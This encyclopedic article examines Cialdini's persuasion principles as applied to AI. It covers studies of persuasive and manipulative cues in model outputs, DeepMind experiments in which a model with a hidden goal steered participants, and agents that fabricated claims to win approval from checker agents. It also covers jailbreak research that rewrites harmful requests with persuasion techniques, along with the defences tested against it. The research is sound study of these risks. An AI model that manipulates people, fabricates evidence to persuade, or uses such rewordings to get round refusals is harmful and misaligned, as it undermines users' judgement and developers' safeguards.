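# Cialdini's principles of persuasion applied to AI manipulation and LLM jailbreaking

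## The seven principles and their two uses in AI research

Cialdini's principles of persuasion are seven kinds of social cue that make people more likely to agree to a request: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity. The American social psychologist Robert Cialdini described the first six in *Influence* (1984) and later added unity. AI researchers use the list in two ways. Some use it to classify the ways an AI system might influence people. Others test whether the same appeals work on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text, when users request things that developers trained them to refuse.

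### Where the list came from

Cialdini began with laboratory experiments, mostly on college students, but came to doubt that he could learn from them how much each principle mattered off campus. So for nearly three years he also studied salespeople, fund-raisers, recruiters, advertisers and others who make their living by getting people to say yes, whom he calls "compliance professionals." He interviewed them and read their sales manuals, but most often he answered newspaper advertisements for trainees under a false identity and let the firms teach him how to sell encyclopedias or dance lessons. He found thousands of tactics and judged that most fell into six categories, each based on a psychological principle. He left out material self-interest, the wish to get the most and pay the least, because he took that motive for granted.

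The list is thus one observer's sorting of sales practice. Cialdini trusted it partly because people who cannot get others to say yes do not last in the trade. That is a fair reason to expect the surviving tactics to have some effect, but a weaker reason to think that there are exactly six principles, and Cialdini himself changed the number. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini’s 7th Principle*, he declined to extend the list in 2014 because he thought the important techniques mostly fitted the original six. Two years later he introduced a seventh principle, unity, in *Pre-Suasion*, and he then added it to the 2021 edition of his first book. *The New Revision of Influence*, a page on his own Influence At Work site, advertises unity as "a new Principle for this edition".

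The seven principles are:

- Reciprocity, the felt duty to give back what one has received. In restaurant studies that Influence At Work's *The Science of Persuasion* describes, one mint with the bill raised tips by about 3%, and two mints raised them by 14%.
- Commitment, also called consistency, the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done. Health centres cut missed appointments by 18% when they had patients write down the appointment details themselves.
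- Social proof, the habit of taking other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own. One person staring at an empty patch of sky attracts little notice. When five people do it, about 80% of passers-by look up.
- Authority, the readiness to follow credible experts. Physiotherapists persuade more patients to do their exercises if they hang their diplomas on the wall.
- Liking, the preference for saying yes to people one likes, who tend to be those who resemble us, praise us or work with us. Business students who first looked for something in common with their opponent reached a deal in 90% of negotiations, against about 55% for students who got straight down to business.
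- Scarcity, the greater desire for what is hard to get. Sales of Concorde seats took off the day after British Airways announced the end of its London to New York service, although nothing about the flight had changed.
- Unity, the pull of a shared identity such as a family, a home town or a team. A graduate who ignores most appeals for money may answer one from an old classmate, even one she never much liked.

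In foot-in-the-door, the best-known technique built on commitment, the requester first makes a small request that almost everyone grants, then a larger one. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes two experiments by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser that gave the technique its name in 1966. In one, callers asked housewives to let several men into their homes to list all the household products. About 22% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. In the other, the researchers asked householders to put up a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Fewer than 17% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 76% of those whom a different person had asked two weeks earlier to display a small road safety sign. Nearly half agreed to the billboard even when the small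 request was for another cause, keeping California beautiful.

### Shortcuts, and how they can mislead

Cialdini argues that people have too little time and attention to weigh every request fully, so they look for a single feature that usually goes with a good decision. For example, experts are right more often than laymen, and popular products tend to be decent. Each principle supplies a cue to "when we will be better off saying yes than no". People rely on these cues most when they are rushed, stressed, uncertain, indifferent, distracted or tired.

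Cialdini's standard illustration is an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer at a library photocopier. When someone asked to jump the queue without giving a reason, 60% of the people waiting agreed. When the person explained that they were in a rush, 94% agreed. When the person gave the empty reason that they had to make some copies, 93% agreed. Cialdini concludes that people responded automatically to the word "because" without examining what followed it. He concedes that other results of Langer's show people behaving far less mechanically. He also concedes that human shortcuts are mostly learned, and more flexible than the fixed animal instincts he compares them to.

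Even a mental shortcut that usually serves people well can be exploited by anyone who can fake the cue it relies on. In Cialdini's toothpaste example, an advertiser who truthfully reports that a brand sells best uses social proof to give shoppers real evidence, and Cialdini counts that advertiser as a partner. An advertiser who hires actors to pose as enthusiastic members of the public also uses social proof, but fakes the evidence. Similarly, a doctor's honest opinion of a drug is a reason to take it, but an actor can fake that authority by wearing a white coat.

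*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, draws a related distinction for AI systems. It uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, either through false information or by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases.

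These two tests do not always agree. Cialdini's brother Richard paid his way through school by reselling used cars, and he gave every interested buyer the same appointment time. The rival buyers were real and Richard told no lies about the car, but Cialdini says the buyers became too agitated to think straight. If the offence is counterfeit evidence, Richard is hard to fault, but he looks like a manipulator under the DeepMind definition because he arranged the scene to get around the buyers' judgement. A researcher who checks only whether an AI system's statements are true would miss this sort of case.

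### How strong the effects are in people

Psychologists usually report such effects as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average score between the group that received the cue and the group that did not, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) pooled 37 foot-in-the-door results from studies in which both requests were for help or charity. People who got the small request first were more willing to agree to the second by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), which is about average for an effect in social psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who got the small request first would be more willing than a random person who did not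 about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. One of their statistical checks suggested that unsuccessful studies might be missing from the record, but another did not, and they conclude that the true effect may be smaller.

Attempts to repeat the original experiment give more reason for doubt. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. The paper also says that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's, whose billboard experiment had only 19 to 25 people in each group.

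Psychologists also disagree about why the technique works when it does. The usual explanation is that people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as helpful and then act accordingly. A telephone experiment that Dolinski reports fits this explanation. In it, 45% of people agreed to a long interview when asked outright, 64% agreed after giving a short one for free, and 33% agreed after being paid for the short one, presumably because they attributed their earlier help to the money. But when Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image and compliance in the same participants, the people whose self-image changed after the small request were not the ones who became more compliant. So a technique can raise compliance even when psychologists dispute the principle said to explain it.

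There is more evidence on scarcity, and most of it is about shopping. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, combined 193 results on purchase intentions from more than 22,000 participants and found a difference of 0.31. These results measure intentions rather than purchases, and 178 of them came from hypothetical set-ups, though the 15 from real ones gave a similar figure. For utilitarian products, limited editions and deadlines had no measurable effect (−0.02 and 0.02), while signs that other customers had nearly emptied the shelf had a clear one (0.41). *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* reports pooled and experimental results suggesting that the benefits of limited-time offers in physical shops may not carry over to online ones.

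Social proof has been measured in live online shops. Parikh's *3 Proven Experiments To Boost Your E-Commerce Sales* cites a study by Qubit, a firm that personalises websites for retailers. Showing visitors how other people had interacted with a product raised revenue per visitor by 2.3% on average, and showing how few items remained raised it by 2.9%. These percentages are not on the same scale as the standardised differences, and they come second-hand from a company with an interest in the result. Still, they measure money that people spent, and the increases are modest.

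Reciprocity has a cleaner replication. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester makes a request so large that people refuse it, then retreats to a smaller one. The retreat looks like a concession, and people feel that they owe one in return. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated Cialdini's 1975 experiment with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. They recount in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* that the results were almost the same as the original ones.

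Dolinski criticizes the list itself. He thinks the six original principles explain a good deal but fit some techniques badly, including those that use fear or guilt, flatter a person's self-image, or briefly make a person act without thinking. He describes studies in which a light touch on the arm made people more willing to sign a petition, and it is not obvious which principle that belongs to. He also points out that researchers often disagree about why a given technique works, so Cialdini's assignment of techniques to principles is open to challenge.

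The categories also overlap. Shoppers infer from empty shelves that a product is scarce and that other people wanted it, which is social proof. Barton and colleagues found that scarcity cues raised a product's perceived popularity by 0.71, more than twice their effect on the intention to buy. Liking and unity overlap too, since similarity contributes to both. Two careful readers could file the same sales message under different principles, which becomes a practical problem when researchers ask people or models to label thousands of messages.

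### From people to language models

In the first use, the AI system does the persuading. Researchers look for the principles in what a model writes to people, and some, like Akbulut and colleagues, also measure whether those people change their minds. Counting the appeals is not enough, because a chatbot that correctly cites a medical body and one that invents a professor both appeal to authority, but only the second fakes evidence.

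In the second use, a person tries to persuade the model. Developers train LLMs to refuse certain requests, such as for help with serious crimes, and a jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets the model to answer one anyway. Zeng and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests using named persuasion techniques, while Meincke and colleagues compared persuasive requests with similar plain ones. Cialdini's explanation does not transfer easily to models, because it rests on human limits of time and attention, and a model is not pressed for time as a person is. If an appeal to authority does work on a model, researchers need another explanation, such as patterns of deference that the model learned from human writing.

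The compliance rate and the attack success rate are easy to confuse. The compliance rate is the share of conversations in which the model does what the user asked. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the permitted attempts succeeds, so it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt works independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, an attack that works one time in ten will succeed on about 65% of requests if the attacker can try ten times. A high attack success rate may therefore be due to a persuasive prompt or simply to many attempts.

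Researchers also have to decide which answers count as successes. Most experiments produce too many answers to read by hand, so researchers use an LLM judge, a second model that receives the request, the answer and a scoring rule and returns a verdict. The judge may wrongly pass an answer that sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful, or miss one that opens with a refusal and then gives the information anyway. If persuasive prompts also change the style of the answers, these errors can affect one side of the comparison more than the other.

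Even with a perfect judge, a rise in compliance does not show that the principle caused it. Adding an appeal to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, changes its tone and may make the request look like fiction or research. A matched control is a prompt meant to differ only in that the persuasive cue is removed or neutralised. For example, to test authority with the harmless request "Call me a jerk", a researcher might tell the model in one version that a famous AI expert said it would help, and in the other that a person with no knowledge of AI said so, keeping the rest word for word. Freedman and Fraser faced the same problem, because the housewives in their study might have let the men in merely because the caller was no longer a stranger. They therefore added one group whom the caller had only told about the organisation, and another who had agreed to answer questions but had not been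 asked any. About 28% of the first group and 33% of the second said yes, much closer to the 22% of women who had received no earlier call than to the 53% who had answered the questions about soap.

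## What AI systems write and how people respond

Researchers who use Cialdini's principles to describe AI influence usually count the passages in a text that fit each principle, to see which appeals models use most often. Fewer researchers have run experiments on people to find out whether the appeals work.

### Labelling what models write

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, studied the advice that models give about changing religion. They posed as a lifelong member of one faith who now felt drawn to another, and asked 20 models for their thoughts. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious and non-religious positions, which gave 3,640 answers. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). To check the judge, six people scored 28 of the answers and highlighted the text that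 had most influenced their scores.

One of the researchers then labeled Cialdini's principles in the highlighted text by hand. Commitment and consistency, counted as one principle, appeared in 23 of the 28 answers, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. The researchers found no reciprocity, scarcity or unity.

Their labels cover some ordinary advice. A suggestion to read a faith's scriptures or attend a service counted as commitment, because small steps can draw a person further in. A remark that the new faith would continue the user's existing values also counted as commitment. References to clergy, scholars or documented history counted as authority, and a remark that many people have such doubts counted as social proof. But visiting a service is also sensible before joining a religion, and nothing suggests that the models were leading up to a larger request, as the requester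 was in the foot-in-the-door experiments.

The 28 answers are also an unusual sample, because the researchers chose four at each of the seven scores to test the judge across the whole scale. As a result, 16 of the 28 were strongly encouraging or strongly discouraging, and the sample can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary answer appeals to authority. Only one person labelled the principles, so there is no second set of labels to compare.

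Two larger studies used a language model to label messages that AI agents sent to one another. Because no people received the messages, the results are evidence about what an AI persuader writes but not about how people react.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and Salesforce, describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. One or two agents in each network had instructions to argue for a position on a policy question, such as climate or gun policy. GPT-5-mini then labelled each of their messages with any of the six original principles that applied. Two people each checked the labels on 50 messages and judged GPT-5-mini right 87.3% of the time. They saw its labels before giving their own judgment, which makes agreement easier than if they had labelled the messages from scratch.

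The persuaders built on GPT models relied most on commitment and social proof and seldom used reciprocity or scarcity, but the mix varied greatly by topic. Authority appeared in 81% of their messages about technology and AI policy but in only 7% of those about cultural norms, of which 95% used liking and 86% used commitment. The choice of model and the presence of a rival persuader mattered much less. A ranking of the principles a model uses most may therefore mostly reflect the topics researchers gave it.

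In most of the tests in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent sought approval for a flawed proposal from another agent that was supposed to check it, for example against a privacy policy. The researchers used an LLM to identify Cialdini's six original principles and two further categories in the conversations. The first, "social engineering", covers peer pressure and appeals to group identity, so it includes much of what Cialdini calls unity. The second, "manipulation", covers exploiting biases such as the reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in. Authority was the most common technique, appearing in 87% of the conversations in which an agent was instructed to persuade. Manipulation, commitment and liking came next.

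Smith and colleagues also paid 247 people to check the judge's persuasion labels in 300 conversations, and the reviewers accepted 76% of them. But when two reviewers looked at the same conversation, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers rejected about a third of the labels for commitment, manipulation and social engineering, compared with about a fifth for the other techniques. For example, the judge had labeled reminders of the other agent's earlier decisions as commitment, while reviewers tended to follow the narrower written definition.

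Studies also define persuasion techniques differently. Smith and colleagues told their reviewers not to count accurate citations of rules or evidence as persuasion techniques, while Israelsen and colleagues counted documented historical evidence as authority, so their figures of 87% and 17 out of 28 do not measure the same thing.

### Why a count of cues does not measure influence

Israelsen and colleagues write that the cues they found "strongly" suggest that the answers may be affecting people's decisions, although they did not measure any effect on users. That inference is weak because how often a cue appears does not show how much it influences readers. Even if readers do change their minds, something else in the message may have persuaded them.

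Smith and colleagues told their persuader agents not to fabricate anything, yet 57% of the persuasion conversations in the three approval tasks contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when the agent was not told to influence. If an agent both appeals to authority and invents a fact, researchers cannot tell from a count of appeals to authority which of the two won the approval.

Readers' replies are also a poor guide to whether they were persuaded. *Belief Cascades* tracked each reader's position through the probabilities that the model assigned to seven possible answers. With GPT-4o and a single persuader, 53.4% of readers moved clearly towards the persuader's side and ended there. Yet across the study, only 0.18% of readers' messages announced a reversal, and 12.4% softened a position. The readers did pick up the persuaders' style of argument. By the second or third round, 94% of their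 messages used a principle that a persuader had used earlier.

To measure influence, researchers need to record what people believe or do before and after reading the messages, and compare them with people who read something else.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The 10,101 participants were made up of 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

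Each participant first marked a view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that argued for one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. Under "explicit steering", the model's instructions were to use particular manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they were to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing information.

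Participants then marked their views again. The researchers counted separately the people who moved further in a direction they already favoured and those who crossed to the other side. They also offered two chances to act on the new view:

- In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition, and could donate part of their bonus for taking part to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a professional adviser, and could stake an extra bonus on the investment plan they had chosen.
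- In the health experiments, they could ask to consult a health adviser, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. The results varied by subject:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both chat versions beat the cards | Explicit steering beat non-explicit, and both beat the cards | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
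| View crossed to the other side | Both chat versions beat the cards | Both chat versions beat the cards | Explicit steering beat non-explicit steering and the cards |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | Both chat versions beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gave up or staked money | No significant difference | Both chat versions beat the cards | No significant difference |

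The model could thus change both beliefs and actions, most in finance and least in health. But the comparison with the cards does not isolate manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that being able to ask questions in a chat may have helped participants engage with the technical details of the investment task, so some of the change may be due to rational persuasion. The cards also differed between topics. Those in the health experiments were written as reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the model looked weak there. Reviews from other users are a standard form of social proof, so the control group in health may have received one of Cialdini's cues.

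Results also differed greatly between countries, mostly between India and the other two. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views, but their existing views strengthened less. Measuring only opinions, or only actions, would have led to a different conclusion about who was easier to influence.

The comparison between the two kinds of steering is more informative about manipulative cues, because both groups talked to the same model. An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight cues and found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the model sometimes used such cues without being instructed to. Despite this difference in propensity (how often the model used manipulative cues), the researchers found no significant difference in efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions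 changed). Across all three subjects, they report a clear advantage for explicit steering on only two outcomes, one in finance and one in health.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These results come from a revised version of the paper, after the team corrected an error in how it had filtered the data. They are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. A model may also appeal to fear or guilt because a person is already resisting. To learn whether appeals to guilt backfire, researchers would have to assign them to conversations at random.

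### How far the eight cues match Cialdini's principles

Akbulut and colleagues did not start from Cialdini. They took their cues from an earlier Google DeepMind classification of harmful persuasion and, after consulting outside experts, kept those that seemed most important for tracking threats to people's ability to decide for themselves. Only two of the eight have a clear counterpart among the seven principles:

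| Manipulative cue | Closest principle |
|---|---|
| Pressure to conform | Social proof |
| False urgency or scarcity | Scarcity |
| Othering and maligning | Unity in part, since hostility to outsiders can strengthen a shared identity |
| Appeals to guilt | None, though guilt may accompany a reminder of a favour or a promise |
| Appeals to fear | None |
| Doubt about one's surroundings | None |
| Doubt about one's own perception | None |
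| False promises | None, since an offer of gain appeals to self-interest, which Cialdini left out |

The three cues the model used most often were fear, othering and guilt, and only othering resembles one of Cialdini's principles. Monitoring a chatbot with Cialdini's list alone would therefore miss much of what the Google DeepMind researchers consider harmful. Dolinski had already objected that the list accounts poorly for fear and guilt in human persuasion, and the objection also applies to AI.

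The eight cues do not include authority, commitment, liking or reciprocity, although authority and commitment were the two most common principles in the religious advice. So the experiments do not show whether an AI system gains anything by using these four principles.

The two lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Cialdini wanted to know what makes people say yes, and included honest appeals, while Akbulut and colleagues were looking for harm. An accurate statement that most doctors recommend a vaccine uses authority and social proof, but it gives the listener good evidence. A model that persuades someone not to trust their own memory does something much worse without using any of the seven principles. Measuring risk with Cialdini's list would therefore flag harmless advice and miss some of the most damaging tactics.

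### An experiment on authority, urgency and social proof

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) varied some of Cialdini's principles directly. The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks each, and in every task an AI system made a suggestion. Some responses claimed expert or official backing, some used urgency, fear or scarcity, some said that most people agreed, and some appealed to the common good. Control responses had comparable content without these appeals. Each appeal had weaker and stronger versions.

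Participants' average scores on a "behavioural vulnerability index", which runs from 0 to 1, were 0.58 for authority, 0.53 for urgency, 0.49 for social proof and 0.46 for the appeal to the common good, compared with 0.22 for the control. Scores rose with the strength of the appeal, for example from 0.41 to 0.74 for authority.

All four appeals scored higher than the control, and the differences among them are much smaller than the gap between any of them and the control. The success of the familiar principles seems to support Cialdini's taxonomy, but the appeal to the common good, which is not on his list, scored almost as high as social proof. Perhaps any emphatic framing raises the index, whichever principle it draws on.

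The index is hard to interpret. It combines whether the person followed the suggestion, a measure of trust, and emotional reaction, but the researchers do not state how much weight each receives. They also do not report compliance separately, so 0.58 does not mean that 58% of people complied. An urgent message could raise the score by making people anxious, even if they ignored the advice. The researchers describe the trust component as the change in a person's trust in AI, but their formula subtracts it, so read literally, a person who comes to trust the system more counts as less vulnerable.

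Some of the statistics do not fit together either. Asif and colleagues give the correlation between the strength of the appeal and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. They also report that the type of message accounts for 41% of the relevant variation in scores (a partial eta squared of 0.41). The usual formula, applied to their own test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, gives about 19%:

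(4 × 28.41) / (4 × 28.41 + 476) ≈ 0.19

That would still be a substantial effect, but it is less than half the published one. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, were about 29 years old on average, and had all used chatbots before. The study is too weak to establish which principle works best, but it is a reason to test authority and social proof in a larger sample, with compliance as a separate outcome.

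### Facts as a rival explanation

Research on political persuasion poses the most serious challenge to the taxonomy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that dense factual claims did most to make AI persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the work, factual richness mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual. They also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) in the US, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

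None of Cialdini's principles describes persuasion through relevant facts. His theory explains how people decide when they do not fully weigh a request, whereas a message full of relevant facts gives them something to weigh. If facts account for most of AI's influence, a researcher who counts appeals to authority and social proof is measuring the smaller part of it.

A defender of the list could answer that a large number of facts is itself a cue. Few people check a dozen statistics in the middle of a chat, and they may take the quantity as a sign that the speaker is an expert, in which case density works through authority. Israelsen and colleagues similarly warn that a dispassionate, factual style may make a chatbot more persuasive because people perceive the information as objective. If people weigh the facts, irrelevant or weak ones should persuade much less than the same number of good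 ones. The difference should be small if people respond to the quantity, much as Langer's empty reason worked nearly as well as a real one at the photocopier.

Under either explanation, a count of factual claims cannot tell rational persuasion from manipulation, because it does not record whether the claims are true.

The finding may also be less general than it first appeared. A result from March 2026 indicates that the effect of dense factual claims on persuasion depends on the model, so a developer would have to test it for each system.

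Another reply on behalf of Cialdini is that the political studies don't measure what he studied, which was whether people agree to requests, such as to buy a car, give to a charity or turn up for an appointment. People can agree to a request without changing their opinions, or change their opinions without acting on them. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, both versions of the chatbot changed people's views and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but neither significantly changed donations. Facts may therefore matter most when a chatbot argues about immigration, while authority or commitment may matter more when it asks for money.

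This reply defends the seven principles only as a guide to getting people to agree to requests. They remain a plausible guide to AI systems that sell, raise funds or run scams, but a much poorer one to systems that change people's political beliefs. Even for requests, the case rests mostly on research with human persuaders, because none of these experiments compares how factual density and Cialdini's principles affect both opinions and compliance.

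## Attacks generated from lists of persuasion techniques

People also use Cialdini's list to try to persuade the model. Researchers can test this easily by having one model rewrite harmful requests with each technique on a list, sending the rewritten requests to another model, and counting the harmful answers. Such studies are good evidence that rewording can defeat a model's refusals, but much weaker evidence about which part of the new wording was responsible.

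### A list of forty techniques

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. It collects 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and groups them into 13 strategies. It uses the term "persuasive adversarial prompt" for a harmful request rewritten with one of these techniques.

Cialdini was one of their sources, and each of his seven principles has a counterpart among the 40 techniques:

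| Cialdini's principle | Closest techniques on the list of 40 |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Favor, negotiation, door-in-the-face |
| Commitment | Foot-in-the-door, public commitment |
| Social proof | Social proof, injunctive norm (what one's group expects) |
| Authority | Expert endorsement, authority endorsement |
| Liking | Complimenting, relationship leverage |
| Scarcity | Supply scarcity, time pressure |
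| Unity | Alliance building, shared values, loyalty appeals |

Even with this generous matching, 24 of the 40 techniques fall outside Cialdini's list, including logic, evidence, storytelling, emotional appeals, threats and lies. The names can also be misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which adapts its definitions from the list of 40, defines "reciprocity" as picking up the other person's arguments or style of speech. Cialdini's reciprocity is closer to another technique on that list, "favor".

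### The scan and the probe

In their first study, Zeng and colleagues tested all 40 techniques on GPT-3.5. They used 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. A fine-tuned model wrote 20 versions of each request with each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the strongest techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Logical appeal is not one of Cialdini's principles. Threats generally did poorly. The best technique depended on the subject of the request. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal practice but less well for political campaigning, and the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotions.

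The second study tested five models in more depth, using 50 harmful requests. The team trained a new rewriting model on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the scan. For each request, the team tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until the judge reported a success. If all 40 failed, the team began another pass, up to ten in total.

After ten passes, the attack had succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama 2 and GPT-4 and on 94% with GPT-3.5. After three passes, it had succeeded on 68% with Llama 2, 88% with GPT-4 and 86% with GPT-3.5, but on none with Claude 1 or Claude 2. PAIR, another attack method, in which a model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's answers, succeeded on 30% with Llama 2, 54% with GPT-4, 42% with GPT-3.5 and 4% with each Claude model.

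These results are out of date, since the models are from 2023 or earlier and the team told Meta and OpenAI about the attack before publishing. The Claude models did not resist every kind of jailbreak. In a separate test, hand-written prompts that set up imaginary scenes succeeded in 376 of 3,850 attempts on Claude 2.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. Their comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 only weakly supports this. After three passes, the attacks had succeeded on one more of the 50 requests with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but after ten passes they had succeeded on one fewer.

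### Defences

The team then tested defences against the prompts. The table gives the attack success rate after ten passes with each defence in place. The last column gives GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10.

| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Another model paraphrases the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
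| Software splits the words into unusual fragments | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Standing instruction not to be easily persuaded | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| GPT-4 summarises the core request | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| A specially trained model summarises it | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Five methods for detecting attacks did worse, with attack success rates of 80% to 88% on GPT-4. The trained summariser nearly stopped the attack because it reduced each prompt to the plain request, which the target model already refused. But it had been trained on prompts of the same kind, and it made GPT-4 considerably less helpful. The standing instruction barely reduced helpfulness, but it still let through more than a third of the requests on GPT-4.

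That instruction also worked against attacks that use no obvious persuasion. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string of gibberish to the request, from 86% to 0%. Zeng and colleagues infer that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that the instruction, which also told the model that it knows right from wrong, made it more cautious in general.

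### The seven principles on their own

In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) used only Cialdini's seven principles. They had an uncensored model rewrite each of 520 harmful requests once per principle, and sent the rewrites to six open models. They counted a request as a success if at least one of its seven versions got a harmful answer.

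Success rates rose on every model, including from 1.5% to 27.7% on Llama 2 and from 0.8% to 29.4% on Phi-4. The paper reports gains of 56% to 97%, but these figures divide each rise by the success rate with persuasion instead of the starting rate. Llama 2's rate rose by 26 percentage points, to 18 times its starting level.

The answers were often less useful than these rates suggest. A second measure scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much relevant harmful information it contained, and Llama 2's answers to persuasive prompts averaged only 0.072. On plain requests, Llama 3 had a higher success rate than Gemma 3 (20% against 2.1%) but a lower average score (0.019 against 0.095). Gemma 3's successes could have contributed at most 0.021 to its average, even if each scored 1, so most of that average must come from answers that the first measure counted as failures.

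Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also ranked the principles for each model by this second measure, and claim that each model has its own "persuasive fingerprint". Scarcity came first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity came last for every model except Llama 3, for which authority came last. Reciprocity may have ranked low because a single message can offer the model little to reciprocate.

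The published rankings, however, come without margins of error, so the order of the seven averages may be due to chance. They also rest on one rewriting model and one set of requests. If that model wrote clumsy appeals to liking, liking would rank lower for every target model, although that alone would not explain why the rankings differ between target models. To establish a fingerprint, researchers would need to get the same order with new requests and a different rewriting model.

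### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

Both studies counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. In the ten-pass probe, an attacker could make 400 attempts per request. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. A 92% success rate can therefore come from prompts that nearly always fail. The scan avoids this problem by reporting the share of individual prompts that worked.

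Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar problem in a published comparison of two other attacks. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 chances per request and the second had one.

The 2025 study gave the plain request one attempt and the persuasive version seven. The fourth column below shows what the plain request would score if it had seven independent attempts, each with the success rate in the second column:

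| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Seven persuasive versions | Plain request, seven attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5.3% |

Vicuna has weak safeguards, so seven plain attempts could in principle succeed more often than the seven persuasive versions. The rise from 19.4% to 71.7% may therefore not be due to persuasion at all. Phi-4 refuses far more reliably, and seven plain attempts would reach only about 5%, so repetition alone cannot plausibly explain its 29.4% success rate.

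Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, so real attempts are not independent. If Vicuna always answered the same 19.4% of requests and always refused the rest, seven attempts would still give 19.4%. The calculated figures are therefore upper limits, which makes the Phi-4 result more convincing and leaves the Vicuna result unresolved.

Zeng and colleagues' own results show this dependence. Their attacks succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 after three passes, which would mean a success rate of about 1.8% per attempt if all attempts were independent and equally likely to work. At that rate, ten passes would have reached 99.9%, but they reached 92%. Some requests were evidently much harder than others.

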